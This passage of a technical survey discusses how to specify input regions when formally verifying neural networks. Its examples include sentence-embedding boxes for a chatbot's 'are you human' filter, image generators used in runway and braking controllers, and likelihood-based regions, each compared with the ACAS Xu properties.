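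The solver verified almost all of the smallest boxes, but only 10 of the 11,209 new medical queries fall inside any of them. Boxes ten times as wide contain many more sentences but are almost impossible to verify. If a paper reported only the verification success rate, the smallest boxes would look like the best choice, so Casadio and colleagues want it to become standard to report the share of new sentences inside the boxes too.

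The boxes in the last row fit the language better. To build each one, the researchers altered a sentence several times, embedded all the versions and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. For the medical queries, these boxes have 200 times the volume of the ±0.05 boxes, yet ERAN proved ten times as many. The researchers also rotated their boxes to fit the points more tightly, so each bound applies to a weighted mix of the 30 numbers. Rotating an ACAS Xu box would make it unreadable because each bound would mix feet with radians, but a box in an embedding space is unreadable even before it is rotated.

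Training the classifiers against the worst points in these boxes and checking them with Marabou, a more exact solver, raised the proved share to 45% for the robot questions and 82% for the medical queries. α,β-CROWN proved 88% of the medical queries.

These two kinds of figure don't give a guarantee for new sentences, because the share of sentences inside boxes counts all the boxes, including those that no solver could prove. If proved and unproved boxes contain sentences equally often, only about 22% of the new robot questions (0.48 × 0.45) lie in a proved box. The share is probably lower for questions that people phrase in their own way, because the new sentences were made with the same kinds of alteration as the boxes.

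A proved box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model, Vicuna, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If the new sentence's vector lies in a proved box, the classifier will still treat it as one. The proof is correct even though the box is the wrong specification. For ACAS Xu, a person can find such a mistake by reading the bounds.

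The researchers limit the harm from misplaced sentences by verifying only the class that the filter must catch. Such a sentence then leads the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when nobody asked, which is harmless. This does not help with genuine questions that lie outside every box.

Here one has to trust the embedding model and the program that alters the sentences. In the main experiments, the embedding model has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the verified classifier. Some other methods avoid points that correspond to no sentence by allowing only listed replacements for each word. A ten-word sentence with eight alternatives for every word yields 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sentences, all of them readable. One then has to trust the list of replacements. Casadio and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes the example of changing "good" to "best", which can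 alter whether one sentence follows from another.

The same survey reports deterministic proofs for networks of up to about a million parameters. Randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer, reached about a billion, but with a small chance that the guarantee is false. These results still concern changes to a given review or news item, so they have the same limits as a norm ball.

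### Bounds on what changes the picture

A more promising approach for images is to bound the conditions that make pictures differ instead of the pixels themselves. For the handwritten 1, let c be a brightness factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and α a rotation between −10 and 10 degrees. Each point in this two-dimensional box produces one picture. These pictures include the tilted 1s that a norm ball leaves out but no speckled ones, and the bounds are easy to understand.

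Brightness alone is easy for a solver, because every pixel is proportional to c. Rotation involves sines, cosines and a blend of neighbouring pixels, so the solver needs approximations, much as it did for the curved edges of the safeable regions in VerticalCAS. Describing changes with a formula instead of pixel by pixel also means trusting that the formula matches the world. It leaves out the new objects that come into view at the edges when a real camera turns, and the shadows that move with the sun. The proof also still starts from a single picture.

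A more general version starts from a physical state s, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. Let g be a program that draws what the camera would see in that state, and let z stand for everything else that affects the picture. The property is then

for every s in S and every z in Z, N(g(s, z)) satisfies P,

where S and Z are boxes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, set up the problem in this way. In their scheme, a network that receives the state directly is the special case in which g passes s on unchanged. The ACAS Xu networks, checked without sensor error, fit that case.

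If the scene is simple enough, such as white lines of known size on flat ground, the program g can be a geometric formula that gives the position of every line in the image. Katz, Corso and colleagues mention earlier closed-loop proofs that depended on such an exact mapping, but object that it often does not exist for complicated real scenes. They instead learn g from examples.

### A generator in place of the camera

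Their controller steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the right wing. A network estimates from the image how far the aircraft is from the centreline (p, in metres) and how far its heading is off (θ, in degrees), and a simple rule sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

To imitate the camera, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained against it to distinguish those images from real ones. This generator takes p, θ and two other numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

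Joining the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The researchers divided the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and computed the lowest and highest steering angle for each cell over all permitted latent values. The rest works as in the closed-loop proofs for HorizontalCAS.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

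Apart from its two latent variables, the domain is as readable as an ACAS Xu box, but the result holds only for images that the generator can produce. To measure how much this leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a solver to find the generated image closest to each training image. They do not expect exact matches, so strictly speaking the proof covers few if any real images. It covers a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and real images lie near that surface. Closing the gap would mean adding a norm ball around every generated image, large enough to reach the real ones. The researchers leave combining the generator with noise to future work.

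A poor generator can make a proof look better than it is. One trained version drew only the stretches between the dashes of the centreline. Proofs based on it would have been valid but would have left out every image with a dash. The fault was visible in the images and confirmed by the distance measure, so a better version was used.

They also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results revealed flawed images near its edges. This was reasonable, since the flaws were in the images and the distances to the training images hardly changed. But they still changed the box after running a solver, and a reader cannot check the new limit against anything physical, as one could check a bound on speed against an aircraft's top speed.

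Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the researchers also reduced the original images from 200 × 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The researchers then replaced the first generator with a smaller network that the solver could handle. All the images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and other weather and times of day were left for later work.

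### The sun's altitude as an input

Akinwande and colleagues address the problem of uninterpretable latent variables. They argue that a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions, so their generator, which they call a stochastic world model, has no noise input. Its extra inputs are physical quantities. The main experiment uses only one, the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

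In the emergency braking task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 camera image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, they first simulated thousands of starting states and latent values to look for a crash. If they found none, they tried to prove that the car always stops in time.

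| Images | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The crashes are weaker evidence against the network than their number suggests. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 m to stop. By calculation, around 3,300 of the 3,464 cells with a crash contain states where even full braking from the start comes too late. As with φ3, many violations occur in situations that no controller could resolve.

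The grey result is complete, but its images are poor. On structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the GAN scores 0.449 on held-out test images. It reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses its structure. The colour world model scores 0.823 with under 29,000 parameters, while a GAN with 3.86 million scores 0.489. The colour result is therefore more informative, but it is incomplete. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of its 1,825 undecided cells.

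In the colour result, the box bounds quantities with a physical meaning, namely distance, speed and the height of the sun. It lets the sun jump to any altitude between one image and the next, which makes the proof harder but covers every real sequence of altitudes. The box does not include rain, fog or other roads. The training images come from a simulator and show a single virtual town.

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their world model to the camera it replaces. For the colour result, they also verified a simpler network than the one in the published benchmark, which uses attention, a mechanism that solvers still handle badly. In a test with equal computing time, they proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the published size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with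 0.38 m for the simpler one.

### Keeping only likely pictures

A third approach keeps pixels as inputs but discards pictures that are too improbable. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Toledo and colleagues introduced the first such method for verification in 2021. They used a model of the environment to focus both the search for counterexamples and the proofs on meaningful regions of the input space.

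*VeriFlow* (2024) applies the idea to digit images with a flow model, a network that converts simple random numbers into pictures and can run in reverse. Each picture has a probability and its own point in the space of random numbers. The solver searches only the most probable region. If the probability depends only on the largest of the random numbers, that region is again a box, though its coordinates are not named quantities. In the published tests, ERAN and Marabou both finished within seconds, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN.

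This removes the speckle and makes counterexamples look more like something a person might write. It assumes that the model's probability estimates are accurate and that improbable images do not matter. The second assumption is risky for a safety case. An operator can exclude an ownship speed that the aircraft cannot reach because it will never occur, but rare images do occur. Suppose, for illustration, that the region keeps the most likely 99% of camera images. At 20 images a second, as in the braking task, the camera would record an image outside the region every five seconds on average. The excluded images may well show unusual conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, for which a proof would be most useful.

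### How sharp is the contrast with ACAS Xu?

The runway and braking results suggest that meaningful boxes are possible even when a network's input is an image. "Within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading" is as clear as any of the ten ACAS Xu properties, and clearer than φ1. Such boxes can be defined wherever a program can generate the image from a few physical variables, provided the program is correct.

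The ACAS Xu proofs have a similar condition, because they take the tracking system's estimates as given. Nobody verified the tracker together with the networks, just as nobody verified the camera.

An engineer can allow for errors more easily in φ3 than in a condition that relies on an image generator. If the tracker's distance may be wrong by 100 ft, widening the φ3 range from 1,500–1,800 ft to 1,400–1,900 ft covers the error, and the box stays readable. A generator's error is a difference between two images. Changing the bounds on position or sun altitude isn't guaranteed to cover it, so the engineer has to go back to allowing pixel changes of some size ε, with no good way to choose ε.

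The number of variables also matters. Describing a runway image takes two variables for the aircraft's state and a few for everything else. A street with pedestrians, parked cars and changing weather might need dozens, and dividing each of only 20 variables into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ cells. A renderer could draw such a street, but an even grid over its settings would have too many cells to check.

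Text has no physical state from which a program could generate a sentence. The nearest equivalent may be a grammar with slots to fill, which produced some of the examples in the robot-question data set. Six slots with ten choices each give a million sentences. A program could run the embedding model and the classifier on all of them, much as Jia and Rinard ran their networks on every grid point, and the embedding gap would not arise. The result would hold only for those million sentences, not for other ways of asking the question.
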